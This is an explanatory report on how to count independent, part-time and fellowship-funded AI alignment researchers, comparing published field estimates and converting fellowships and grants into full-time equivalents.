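# Counting independent and part-time alignment researchers funded by small grants and fellowships

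## Who these researchers are and what a field count measures

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. It is part of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and governance. Permanent jobs in alignment research are at AI companies, non-profit research groups, universities and a few government institutes. Many people do the research without such a job. Some live on grants that will run out in a few months, some are on short fellowships, and some do it alongside a degree or an unrelated job.

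People usually estimate the size of the field by listing organisations, estimating how many staff at each work on safety, and adding up the results. This organisation-based count leaves out anyone without an organisation and can count someone attached to two organisations twice. How much this matters depends on who these people are and exactly what is being counted.

### Four people

Take four invented people working under real arrangements: a grantee, a fellow, an engineer and a postdoc.

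An independent alignment researcher might be someone who left a software job and now works at home on a six-month stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has supported many individual researchers. The LTFF published a partly fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, which includes a similar stipend for someone continuing independent AI safety research. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that houses the LTFF, counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. Some of that money went to other causes, because the fund's remit was the long-term future in general, though in recent years it focused mostly on AI risk.

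The LTFF is closing. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the managers' 2026 announcement, they will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding round shared by several donors. The rest will seed the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds has set up for much the same purpose as the LTFF. The new fund also accepts applications from individuals, and its grants will typically stay below $150,000. A grantee may well continue the same work next year with a different funder.

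The fellow spent the summer of 2026 in Berkeley with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a full-time research fellowship that has run since 2021 and pairs each participant with one or more experienced mentors. The summer cohort was the largest up to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki, which keeps a copy of the programme's page. It lasted 12 weeks. MATS (2026) then moved to three fellowships a year and added a 10-week autumn cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December and paid $5,000 a month. The next cohort, from 19 January to 10 April 2027, is 12 weeks long again and pays $6,400 a month (MATS 2026).

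According to MATS's programme page *Autumn 2026*, fellows in that cohort commit 40 hours a week, though exceptionally strong candidates with other duties can sometimes agree on 20. When the main programme ends, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Someone counted as a "12-week fellow" may therefore be a full-time researcher for well over a year. The label also covers people who do no alignment research, since MATS now has tracks in biosecurity, policy, and founding new organisations.

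The engineer has a day job and gives ten hours a week to AI Safety Camp (AISC), where small online teams each do a short project under a project lead. AISC's *11th edition* listed 27 public projects, with work running from 12 January to 19 April 2026 and final presentations planned for the following week. Over those fourteen weeks the engineer would work 140 hours, which a MATS fellow works in three and a half weeks. The number of participants in 2026 does not seem to be public. While raising money for this edition, AISC estimated that a version with 40 projects and stipends would support more than 150 people. At the same team size, 27 projects would have roughly 100 participants.

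The engineer was unpaid. When AI Safety Camp recruited project leads for 2026, it had no money for stipends and expected any late grant to cover only participants in low-income countries. Volunteers like this don't appear in funders' records. Some camp participants may also not be doing alignment research. The camp's announced project list includes work on probes, which are simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour, and on protocols for controlling untrusted models. It also includes a YouTube channel, a writers' circle and an activist campaign for a permanent ban on superintelligence. A count of the whole safety movement might include the people on those last three projects, but a count of alignment researchers should leave them out, which means checking the camp's projects one by one.

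That leaves the postdoc, who works on something else at a university and thinks about alignment in spare hours, perhaps writing up an idea once or twice a year. No programme or funder has this person's name. Estimates of the field are known to be unreliable for academics in general. The person who made a widely repeated 2022 estimate commented under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that the number of safety researchers in academia had probably grown faster than the staff of new organisations linked to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of this funding, and that the true total could therefore be much higher. The comment gave no data for this suspicion, and it concerned academics who work on safety as part of their job, who are easier to find than the postdoc.

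### Headcount, FTE, person-years and snapshots

An independent researcher is someone who does alignment research without an employer for that work, usually on a grant or savings. Both the grantee and the postdoc fit this definition, because the postdoc's university pays for other work. A fellow, which some programmes call a "scholar", is a participant in a fixed-term research programme. The engineer counts as a fellow while the camp lasts. An alumnus is someone who has finished a programme, whatever they do now.

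People often confuse four common measures. Headcount is the number of different people, however much each works. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the amount of work one full-time person does, so two half-time people make one FTE. A person-year is one FTE for twelve months. A snapshot count is the number of people active on a given date, rather than at any time during the year.

Suppose someone holds a grant from 1 March to 31 August and works on it half-time.

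| Measure | Result for this person |
|---|---|
| Headcount for the year | 1 |
| FTE | 0.5 from March to August, 0 in the other months |
| Person-years | 0.25 (half-time for half a year) |
| Snapshot count | 1 on 1 June, 0 on 1 October |

All of these are correct. But averaged over the calendar year, the same person comes to 0.25 FTE, so an FTE figure means little unless its author states the period.

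Suppose a funder gives 100 people six-month, half-time grants in a year, with 50 starting in January and 50 in July. The headcount is 100, but only 50 people are active on any date, and together they supply 25 FTE, or 25 person-years over the twelve months. Two analysts could therefore count the same list of grants correctly and publish totals that differ by a factor of four.

The choice of date can matter as much as the choice of unit. Suppose the grantee's stipend funded full-time work from March to August. A headcount for all of 2026 would then include four people. A snapshot on 15 February would include the engineer and the postdoc, and one on 15 July would include the grantee, the fellow and the postdoc. By 15 December, the stipend has run out, the camp has ended and MATS is between cohorts, so a snapshot would include only the postdoc, unless the fellow won an extension or the grantee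 found new funding. The postdoc appears in all three snapshots despite giving the least time.

The postdoc raises a different question about how little work should be enough to qualify. Anyone who publishes a headcount has set a threshold, knowingly or not, and the total depends heavily on it. If a thousand academics each gave alignment two hours a week, a headcount with no minimum would rise by a thousand, while a count in FTE would rise by 50, taking a 40-hour week as full-time.

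Even after the unit is settled, churn can make a count wrong. Churn means that people enter, pause, change status or leave during the period of the count. On AI Safety Camp's fundraising page for its 12th edition, a 2026 participant describes using the camp to move from a US government career into full-time AI safety work. Depending on the month, a count could record this person as a civil servant with a side project, someone between jobs, or a full-time member of the field.

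Double counting means adding the same person, or the same working time, to a total more than once. This can happen in many ways because the field's programmes feed into one another. Someone who has finished MATS or an earlier camp qualifies to lead an AISC project. A team that worked on modularity at the sixth camp later received $125,000 from the LTFF, so the same people appear on a camp list and in a grant database. MATS fellows with mentors at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, work from its offices, so someone counting carelessly could count them both as fellows and as the centre's staff.

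### Who uses field counts

Field counts are most familiar from arguments about neglect. One more person is said to achieve more on a problem where few people work than on a crowded one, so a small total is a reason to join or to give money. For years, people making this argument cited the claim that "Only 400 people work in AI safety". An update in the same comment thread put the 2025 figure at about 1,100 FTE. The old figure was in people and the new one is in FTE, so comparing them does not give a reliable growth rate. Similar figures also appear in the general press. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her column relies on a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies, which leaves out all four people described above.

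Full-time equivalents (FTE) or person-years are better units than headcount for arguing that alignment is neglected, because that claim is about how much work the problem is getting. Counting a part-time researcher the same as a full-time one makes the field look more crowded than it is, while leaving out independent researchers makes it look less crowded.

Funders and programme designers use counts to decide what the field lacks. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), a paper on whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers and researchers for alignment work, describes the several hundred scholars MATS has supported since 2021 as a meaningful contribution but a small one relative to the need. That conclusion may be right, but it depends on present capacity, and the figure is a cumulative headcount. MATS put its total at more than 450 researchers in a notice for the summer 2026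 cohort, and now reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Many of that 75% have jobs at organisations, so an organisation-based count would already include them.

EA Funds, by contrast, argues for the Transformative AI Fund by saying that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals but too few organisations able to hire the people they train. If so, there should be a sizeable and perhaps growing group of trained researchers who live on stipends or work unpaid. A good count of independent researchers would help test this claim. A planner would want the count both in person-years, to set stipend budgets, and as the number of people present at one time, to work out how many mentors a programme needs.

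Counts are also used in ratios, of which researchers per grantmaker has had the most attention lately. If the field follows the growth curve of the 2025 estimate, it might have 1,400 FTE in 2026. Divided among 50 full-time grantmakers, a plausible round number, that is 28 FTE each. This average doesn't reflect how many funding decisions grantmakers make, because many of those researchers work for companies or governments and never apply for a grant, while independent researchers apply repeatedly. Someone who lives on six-month grants needs two decisions a year, while a ten-person organisation on an annual grant needs one. The independent researcher therefore requires twenty times as many decisions per FTE, and *Closing the LTFF* names grants to individuals among the kinds that could be legally complex and slow to handle. A headcount of grantmakers also overstates how much grantmaking gets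 done, because the LTFF relied largely on managers who spent only a minority of their working time on grants.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no reliable count of the field for this year, with or without independent researchers. The estimate in general use is still *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), whose data end in September 2025. Its author guessed what share of each organisation's staff worked on safety, and at least one reader thought the result much too low. A 2026 figure projected from this estimate would also omit whatever the 2025 list left out.

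## How published counts of the field treat independent researchers

Stephen McAleese's count of the field, the best-known one, listed independent researchers in a separate row in 2022 but not in 2025. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, published another estimate between those two. McAleese's 2022 method would probably have found a grantee who wrote online about alignment, but his 2025 method would probably have missed the same person.

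### The "Other" row in 2022

McAleese's 2022 estimate lists 21 organisations and academic groups that did technical AI safety research, with a best guess and a 95% range for the number of researchers at each. The best guesses add up to 197. Another row, labelled "Other", adds 80 people, for a technical total of 277. McAleese rounded this to 300 and added about 100 people in governance and other non-technical work to get the familiar total of 400.

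"Other" is 29% of the technical total and more than three times the size of the largest organisation on the list, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which has 25.

To fill the row, McAleese took everyone who had posted in roughly the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for technical writing on alignment. McAleese then removed anyone who worked at one of the listed organisations, after a reader pointed out that an earlier version had counted many authors twice. According to a footnote, some of those who remained were independent researchers, such as John Wentworth. Others, such as a writer known as carado, were in programmes like MATS and Refine, an incubator for new approaches to alignment. The rest were master's and doctoral students working on AI safety, such as Marius Hobbhahn. McAleese didn't publish the number in each group, so readers can't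 tell how many of the 80 were independent researchers.

The unit is also doubtful, because the row is in practice a headcount included in an FTE total. McAleese set out to measure FTE, which is feasible for an organisation with a staff page, but a list of forum authors doesn't show how many hours each person works. The number of posts doesn't help much either. In the curve McAleese fitted to the forum's output, about five times as many people had posted once in six months as had posted twice, and a single post could come from someone working full-time on a hard problem or from the postdoc in the previous section who thinks about alignment at weekends.

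Its range, 15 to 150, is by far the widest in the table. McAleese added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately to get a range of 99 to 558 for the whole technical field, so this row accounts for 135 of the 459 researchers between those totals.

The 80 also exclude anyone who did not post on the forum in that half-year. Someone three months into a first stipend may have published nothing yet, and others publish in journals, on their own sites or only in private documents. The row could therefore be too low in headcount, and it could be too high in FTE because some authors worked part-time.

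McAleese handled governance researchers similarly. In 2022, about 45 people had Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", and roughly 8 of them belonged to none of the listed organisations, so McAleese entered 10 in an "Other" row. By 2025 more than 300 profiles had the tag, which *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* treats as evidence that the field has grown. McAleese didn't check this time how many of the 300 lacked a listed employer. At the 2022 proportion, a little over 50 would, though the longer list of organisations should cover some of them.

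### The 80,000 Hours estimate

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of how many people work directly on reducing existential risks from AI, from 300 to 400 full-time equivalents (FTE). Hilton explained the new figure the following month in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). The new estimate has a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 FTE, and about three-quarters of the 400 FTE is technical research. The increase came from a better method, so it isn't evidence that the field grew. Hilton spent about two days on the new figure, compared with three or four hours on the old one.

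Hilton combined three estimates. One used AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. Another adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic computer science. The third was McAleese's, with minor changes to how it sorted the organisations.

| Starting point | Technical FTE (90% interval) | How someone without an employer could enter |
|---|---|---|
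| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | Only if the database ties them to an organisation |
| Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | No stated route; academics enter as a share of their discipline's work |
| McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | Through the "Other" row |

Hilton then took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For the technical figures it is about 312. Removing "Other" from McAleese's estimate lowers that estimate from 267 to 187 and the mean to about 277, so the 80 people in that row add only about 35 FTE to the 80,000 Hours total. This assumes that Hilton kept the row, which seems likely because 267 is close to McAleese's own figure of 277. If the AI Watch estimate had also included those 80 people, the mean would have risen to about 350.

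These changes are small compared with the interval of 200 to 1,000 and with the gap between 196 and 580, much of which probably comes from academics. Of the three approaches, only Leech's directly allows for university researchers who work on alignment part-time, and it does so by guessing what fraction of a discipline's work is relevant. That may be the only practical way to include them, but it produces no names to check against a grant database or a list of fellows.

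Hilton's estimate also deliberately excludes anyone who is "skilling up" for a career in the field and not yet working directly on the problem, so someone on a grant to study machine learning doesn't count, however well documented the grant is. A MATS fellow writing a paper with a mentor could be counted or excluded. McAleese had put programme participants and students into "Other" without any such test, and Hilton's note includes no mention of removing them. The final figure of 400 may therefore be an average of estimates that follow different rules about trainees.

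A reader of Hilton's post objected to separating people who work "directly" on existential risk from others whose research is technically indistinguishable. The distinction is even harder to draw for independent researchers. An analyst who is unsure about an employee can check the employer's stated purpose, but an independent researcher may have only a few posts and a grant application, which is usually private.

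Hilton argued that more work on the estimate wasn't worthwhile, because the field would look highly neglected at either 300 or 400 FTE. That is a fair argument for someone choosing a career, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know how many people depend on stipends, since an error of 100 FTE could be larger than that whole group.

### AI Watch and the people it misses

AI Watch lists individuals, so it seems a natural place to find independent researchers. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik. The site has no firm rules for inclusion. Rice looked for public work on AI safety that was original or summarised the subject in a new way, and thought a couple of blog posts might be enough. By that standard, almost any active independent researcher would qualify.

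Rice found people informally, through online discussions, lists of workshop participants and similar leads. According to the site, the database covers the main organisations, and the people missing are "mostly individual researchers", along with former staff and interns. Many start and end dates are also missing. Counts based on the database will therefore undercount people who never had an employer in the field, and may include people who have left it.

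In late 2022 a reader of McAleese's estimate complained that AI Watch had no entry for Wentworth, Quintin Pope, Vivek Hebbar, Rebecca Gorman or Mark Xu, many of whom were mentors at MATS. The reader also found several organisations missing, including Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center. At the time 80,000 Hours still gave a figure of 300, which the reader believed was based only on AI Watch.

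This was one person checking the names that came to mind, so it doesn't give an error rate, and Rice may have added some of those names before Hilton used the data. But Wentworth's absence is hard to explain, because McAleese's chart of posts per author shows Wentworth as the most prolific writer on the Alignment Forum. If an informal search could miss the most visible independent researcher in the field, it probably missed many less visible ones.

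Even a better database would have been of limited benefit, because Hilton estimated the FTE at each organisation in AI Watch from its listed staff and researchers. This method would have missed an entry for Wentworth with no organisation attached.

### The 2025 count

McAleese's 2025 estimate lists 70 technical organisations with a total of 604 active full-time-equivalent staff. Another version of the post gives 620, mainly because it lists Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, twice. The lower figure is better, although people also quote the higher one.

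The technical and non-technical lists no longer include "Other". Several rows are named after a professor but cover a whole research group. Only two rows cover a single named person, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, and neither is clearly an independent researcher. Yampolskiy is a professor at the University of Louisville. Byrnes has funding from the Astera Institute, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas. On a strict definition, the 604 FTE may include no identifiable independent researchers.

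Of the three people McAleese gave as examples in 2022, the two who joined or started an organisation are still in the count. Hobbhahn went on to lead Apollo Research, which has 19 FTE on the new list, and Carado founded Orthogonal, which has one. Wentworth, who carried on without an organisation, has no row, although Arb Research names Wentworth under two agendas and lists several pieces of work from 2025.

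It is less clear how the 2025 list counts fellows. It gives MATS 20 FTE, Constellation 18, and the London Initiative for AI Safety and related programmes 10. These figures could cover permanent staff, fellows averaged over the year, or some of each. A reader of the 2022 estimate put that summer's MATS cohort at about 31 fellows, so 20 can't be a headcount of everyone present during a cohort of that size or larger. Anyone adding MATS fellows to the 2025 total would first have to ask McAleese what the 20 stands for.

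McAleese doesn't explain why "Other" disappeared, but the method makes it unsurprising. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations and then visited their websites. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* describes its FTE figures as intuitive guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output. The method included no replacement for the 2022 search through the forum's authors.

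Errors in counting staff at large employers may affect the total more than errors in counting independent researchers. McAleese assessed the AI companies by their published research and counted the teams working full-time on safety, which gave 40 FTE for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. One reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40. If so, correcting that figure would add as much to the total as ten full-time independent researchers.

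The main objection came from a researcher at CHAI, who argued that McAleese had counted the people working at AI safety organisations. That number is useful to know but probably well below the number working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant work at places that don't use the label. The researcher also thought that CHAI had about 18 technical FTE, while McAleese's list gave 10.

McAleese agreed with the main point, called the total a proxy for the size of the field, and offered to consider adding an "other" category. McAleese's example was an employed language model researcher who works on safety part-time, splitting the week between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. The 2022 row was mostly for people with no listed employer, so a revived "other" category could include academics and company staff but still leave out everyone on a stipend. The CHAI researcher replied that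 some people work almost entirely on safety without describing it that way. Neither of them mentioned independent researchers.

### What the missing row does to growth rates

The two McAleese estimates are about three years apart, and the ratio between them depends heavily on how "Other" is treated.

| Comparison | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technical totals | 277 | 604 | 30% |
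| The same, with the higher 2025 version | 277 | 620 | 31% |
| Without "Other" and the two one-person rows | 197 | 602 | 45% |
| The same, with the higher 2025 version | 197 | 618 | 46% |

At 30% a year the field doubles in about 2.6 years, and at 45% in about 1.9.

The published totals aren't directly comparable because the first includes independent researchers, fellows and students and the second mostly doesn't. How much this matters depends on how the number of those people changed after 2022, which nobody recorded. If there were still 80 of them in 2025, including them would raise growth from 30% to about 35%. If their number had roughly tripled, as the staff of the listed organisations did, there would have been about 240 of them and growth would be 45%.

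Removing "Other" from the 2022 figure creates a new problem in comparing it with the 2025 figure, because McAleese also searched more thoroughly in 2025. The new list includes eleven groups with listed start dates of 2021 or earlier that have no row in the 2022 estimate, including the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Constellation, MATS and Sharon Li's research group at Wisconsin. Together they have 94 FTE, a total that combines growth since 2022 with people who were already there when McAleese first counted.

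Leaving these eleven groups out of the 2025 figure reduces it to 508 and the annual growth rate to 37%. Adding them to the 2022 figure at their present size instead raises that figure to 291 and reduces the growth rate to 27%. They were probably smaller in 2022, so on this correction alone the staff of listed organisations grew by between 27% and 37% a year. The published 30% falls inside that range partly by luck, because dropping the independents made growth look slower and finding older groups for the first time made it look faster.

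MATS fellows are especially hard to compare across years because they were counted under "Other" in 2022, while the programme has its own row in 2025. An analyst who deletes "Other" but keeps the MATS row removes some fellows from the 2022 count and may leave their successors in the 2025 count.

McAleese's own growth rates come from curves fitted to the history of the field, and these curves handle independents inconsistently. For the 2022 curve, which rises by 28% a year, McAleese treated the Alignment Forum as an organisation founded in 2018 that had grown steadily to 50 researchers, although the same post's main table gives 80. The curve in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* rises by 21% a year and contains no such entry.

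The newer curve is also based on the simplifying assumption that every organisation has always been its present size. It therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This overstates the early counts and makes later growth look slower. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing this work then, and McAleese agreed that the curve's figure of about 50 was too high.

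Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between the two posts, as though the newer search had found people the earlier one missed. If the same pattern held for the present, the true figure might be 50 to 100% above the published one. McAleese replied that the list was longer and that the method for reconstructing earlier years had changed, so at least part of the increase came from the new method.

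The reader's reasoning is still useful for organisations, which tend to leave a website and a founding date that someone can find later, but it is less useful for people on short grants. A researcher who lived on a stipend in 2023 and then went back to software engineering will probably never appear in a revised list, so revisions won't show how many such people there were.

### Small subfields

Eighty missing people would add about 13% to a total of 604. In a small subfield, two can change the picture.

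Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, agents and rational choice, meant as groundwork for aligning very capable systems. On the 2025 list, the active organisations with this label are Dovetail Research (5 FTE), CORAL (2) and Orthogonal (1). Wentworth and David Lorell work together on a theory of how minds form concepts, which is close to agent foundations. If both work full-time, adding them raises the subfield's total from 8 to 10 FTE, or by 25%, while adding two people to the 122 FTE in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of AI models, raises that total by less than 2%.

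Arb Research's survey offers a check on McAleese's count because it groups people by what they work on, regardless of who employs them. It covers a year of alignment papers and Alignment Forum posts, and names 15 different people under agent foundations and two neighbouring agendas, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda. Some of the 15 belong to Dovetail or CORAL and would already be among McAleese's 8 FTE. Others, including Wentworth, Lorell and Thane Ruthenis, have no evident place on McAleese's list.

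The 15 names are a sample and don't include hours worked, so they can't simply replace the 8. Arb's FTE estimates are loose as well: 1 to 10 for natural abstractions, 3 for the learning-theoretic agenda and none for agent foundations. The team spent only about two hours on each entry. Adding up its estimates for the whole field would also count some people more than once, since Wentworth, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat each appear under more than one agenda. The survey is much more useful as a source of names to look for than as a total.

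An organisation-based count can also record a change of employment as a decline in research. The 2025 list marks the technical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the main employer in agent foundations, as having closed in 2024. Removing its 10 FTE reduces the subfield's count from 18 to 8. But Arb Research's survey includes new work in 2025 by Demski and Eisenstat, who both used to work at MIRI, so some of the apparent loss was people continuing their research elsewhere or alone.

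Byrnes's row is the only one labelled brain-like AI, so if McAleese had applied the usual rule and listed only organisations, the count would have shown no researchers in that subfield. Arb estimates the subfield at 1 to 5 FTE.

### Estimates since the 2025 count

There is no full count for 2026. The closest thing to a newer total is a brief estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, which says "a few thousand" people are focused on the most important risks from advanced AI. The article cites McAleese's figure of 1,100 for technical and non-technical work together and suggests that it may be too low. It gives no breakdown or method for its estimate, which is in people, while Hilton's 400 was in FTE.

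80,000 Hours attributes the suspected undercount to McAleese including only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. That is a little unfair, since the list has university groups and companies that don't. The explanation also covers only employers, and the article doesn't mention people without one. Those people could hardly account for the difference anyway. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, McAleese's total is missing about 1,900 people. Even if the 80 people in the 2022 "Other" row had tripled to 240, they would equal only about an eighth of that number.

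## Converting fellowships, grants and part-time work into full-time equivalents

Programmes and funders usually publish the number of people they supported, while organisation-based counts are in FTE. Anyone who wants to add fellows and independent researchers to such a count has to turn people into working time first. The formula is short:

**Person-years = the sum, over everyone counted, of (share of full-time hours spent on alignment research) × (months active in the year ÷ 12)**

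Over a calendar year, the total person-years equal the average FTE. For any other period, the average FTE is the total person-years divided by the length of the period in years. For example, fifty person-years spread over sixteen months average 37.5 FTE.

### Finding the hours and the months

The share is often two fractions multiplied together, because a grantee may work half-time and give only part of that time to alignment. The result also depends slightly on how many hours count as full-time. Ten hours is 0.25 of a 40-hour week and 0.29 of a 35-hour week. The calculations below use 40 hours.

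Few programmes publish the hours people actually worked, so the usual substitute is the advertised time commitment. Participants accept that commitment before they know how busy they will be, so for people with jobs or exams it is probably nearer a maximum than an average. If a programme gives a range, it is better to calculate both ends than to rely on the midpoint. A grant description such as "six-month stipend" gives the months but rarely the hours. Full-time is a reasonable guess only if the stipend is large enough to live on. A short survey of twenty or thirty participants would improve on any of these guesses.

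The conversion should use the months the person worked, which can differ from the months in which the funder paid. Someone who receives a six-month stipend in November 2026 can contribute at most two months of work to that year, even though the grant counts toward the funder's 2026 total. Programme dates are easier to find than individual work dates, but they don't show who left early.

### The OECD's rules for counting researchers

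National statisticians have dealt with part-time research for decades. Most follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for statistics on research and development. It recommends collecting both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE). Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, and counting everyone who does any research would overstate it. The OECD treats FTE as the main figure for comparisons between countries.

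It defines FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research in a period, divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. In one of its examples, an employee on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research and works for half the year counts as 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.12 FTE, the same result as the formula above.

Each person counts as at most one FTE per year, even if they have several roles. For example, a company's safety researcher who also mentors a student project in the evenings still counts as one FTE.

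The OECD also advises statisticians to leave out people who spend less than 0.1 FTE on research over the year, which it equates to about 20 working days. A MATS fellow qualifies, with 50 working days in a ten-week programme. The engineer from the first section, who gave AISC ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, worked the equivalent of 17.5 eight-hour days and falls just short of the minimum. The postdoc would need to spend about four hours a week on alignment all year to qualify.

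The minimum keeps people who barely take part out of a headcount, but it can also remove real work from an FTE total. Five hundred people like the engineer would together supply more than 30 person-years. An alignment count could apply the minimum only to its headcount and show the smaller contributions on a separate line of its FTE table, although the OECD requires both totals to cover the same people. In either case, the test should include everything a person did in the year, so that someone who did the camp in spring and another part-time project in autumn would pass.

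For headcounts, the OECD prefers the number of people active on a chosen date. Fellowship programmes instead publish totals of everyone active at any time in the year, which the OECD warns are prone to double counting.

The rules on students and outside staff are harder to apply because the OECD collects its figures from institutions that perform research, and each person has to be linked to one of them, either as an employee or as an outsider working on its projects.

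| Person | Treatment under the OECD's rules | Use in an alignment count |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student whom the university pays to do research | Internal staff | Count once, after checking whether the university group is already on the list |
| Doctoral student with outside money or none, working on the university's research | External staff | The same |
| Doctoral student doing only independent research | Left out of staff totals | Count if the work is on alignment |
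| Self-employed researcher working on an organisation's project | External staff | Count, after checking the organisation's own figure |
| Grantee working alone | No clear place, unless as a one-person business | Count |
| Volunteer on a non-profit's project | External staff, under strict conditions | Depends on the treatment of unpaid time, discussed below |

Applied strictly, these rules would exclude many of the people an analyst is trying to count. A doctoral student with an LTFF grant for a project unrelated to the supervisor's would be left out, and a grantee working at home might be too. The OECD's arithmetic works well for this field, but an alignment count should drop the requirement that research take place inside an institution.

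### Counting each part-timer as one half

A rougher convention counts every part-time researcher as half a full-time researcher. It needs no data on hours, and it is tolerably accurate for a group whose hours are spread evenly between almost none and almost full-time, because the overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) matches newcomers with mentors for three-month, part-time remote projects. In spring 2026, projects typically took 5 to 20 hours a week, or 0.125 to 0.5 of a 40-hour week. Counting each participant as half of a full-time equivalent would therefore use the top of the typical range.

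The rule also leaves out duration, and this causes the larger error. Kairos (2026), the non-profit that runs SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 participants in the round it was filling around September. Taking 500 as the number:

| Method | Person-years |
|---|---|
| 5 hours a week for three months | 16 |
| 12.5 hours a week for three months | 39 |
| 20 hours a week for three months | 63 |
| One half each, for three months | 63 |
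| One half each, with no adjustment for length | 250 |

Adding 250 to an annual total overstates SPAR's contribution at least fourfold, and perhaps sixteenfold. Even when the half rule is the best available estimate of hours, the calculation should still account for each programme's length in months, because programmes almost always publish their dates.

### Three worked cases

The 2026 summer cohort of MATS had 120 fellows working full-time for 12 weeks, which is 120 × 12/52, or about 28 person-years. MATS then shortened its autumn programme to 10 weeks. It doesn't seem to have published the size of the autumn cohort, but a cohort of 120 would have supplied about 23 person-years.

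This method divides by all 52 weeks of the year, although employees spend some of them on holiday and fellows on a ten-week programme probably take little time off. The OECD counts 20 days as a tenth of a year, which implies about 200 working days. On that basis, ten weeks of full attendance is a quarter of a year and the 120 fellows supply 30 person-years. This higher figure is arguably a fairer comparison with permanent staff. But the remaining calculations use the calendar method because it matches the OECD's own example, in which six months of full-time research counts as 0.5, and is easier for others to reproduce.

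Most of the research time at MATS comes after the main programme. For the summer cohort, MATS expected about 75% of fellows to continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Ninety people on these extensions would supply 45 to 90 person-years, compared with 28 from the summer itself. If all ninety began in September, 30 of those person-years would fall in 2026 and the rest in 2027.

Some grant descriptions give the hours and months the formula needs, but the subject of the work still needs checking. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, describes one award as a four-month stipend for 3 FTE, which equals one person-year. The three recipients were building Manifold, a forecasting website, so their share of time on alignment research was zero and the grant adds nothing to an alignment count.

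AISC had roughly 100 participants in 2026, by the first section's estimate. If each worked ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, as the engineer did, they supplied 100 × 0.25 × 14/52, or about 7 person-years. If they averaged 20 hours a week, they supplied about 13. The camp had nearly as many people as the MATS summer cohort but, at ten hours a week, did about a quarter as much work.

### How much work the fellows of 2026 did

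People discussing the field's supply of talent often repeat that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The number appears to come from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, published in April to announce a residency for non-researchers. They wanted to show that training for researchers had far outgrown training for managers, organisers and founders, which had only about 300 places by their count.

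According to a footnote, the estimate is a projection. It draws on public and private information and extrapolates from actual data through late 2024. The separate analysis behind it doesn't seem to be public, so nobody outside can check the figure for each programme. The footnote does list the twenty programmes:

- AI Safety Camp, Algoverse, Apart, Astra and Anthropic Fellows
- the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), GovAI, the Center on Long-Term Risk, ERA and the Future Impact Group
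- IAPS, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, Pivotal and MARS
- MATS, SPAR, XLab, the MIRI Fellowship and Dovetail

These programmes differ in hours, length and subject. AISC and SPAR are part-time, while MATS is full-time. Pivotal's fellowship, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, is three weeks shorter than the MATS summer programme. GovAI and IAPS work on policy, so an alignment count should exclude most of their fellows.

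The table shows what the same 2,000 to 2,500 people would contribute under different assumptions.

| Assumed hours and length | 2,000 fellows | 2,500 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| All full-time for 12 weeks | 462 person-years | 577 person-years |
| All full-time for 9 weeks | 346 | 433 |
| Half full-time for 12 weeks, half on 10 hours a week for 13 weeks | 293 | 367 |
| A quarter full-time for 12 weeks, the rest on 10 hours a week for 13 weeks | 209 | 261 |
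| All on 10 hours a week for 13 weeks | 125 | 156 |
| All on 5 hours a week for 13 weeks | 63 | 78 |

Using the top of the published range instead of the bottom raises each result by a quarter, but changing the hours and length can change a result more than sevenfold. The most useful next step in improving this estimate would be to find out how many of the fellows were full-time.

The third row is probably the most accurate. SPAR alone took more than 500 people in its latest round. If its spring round was almost as large, SPAR may have supplied about two-fifths of the year's fellows, and AISC adds about a hundred more. About half of the fellows would then be part-time, before counting those in other programmes.

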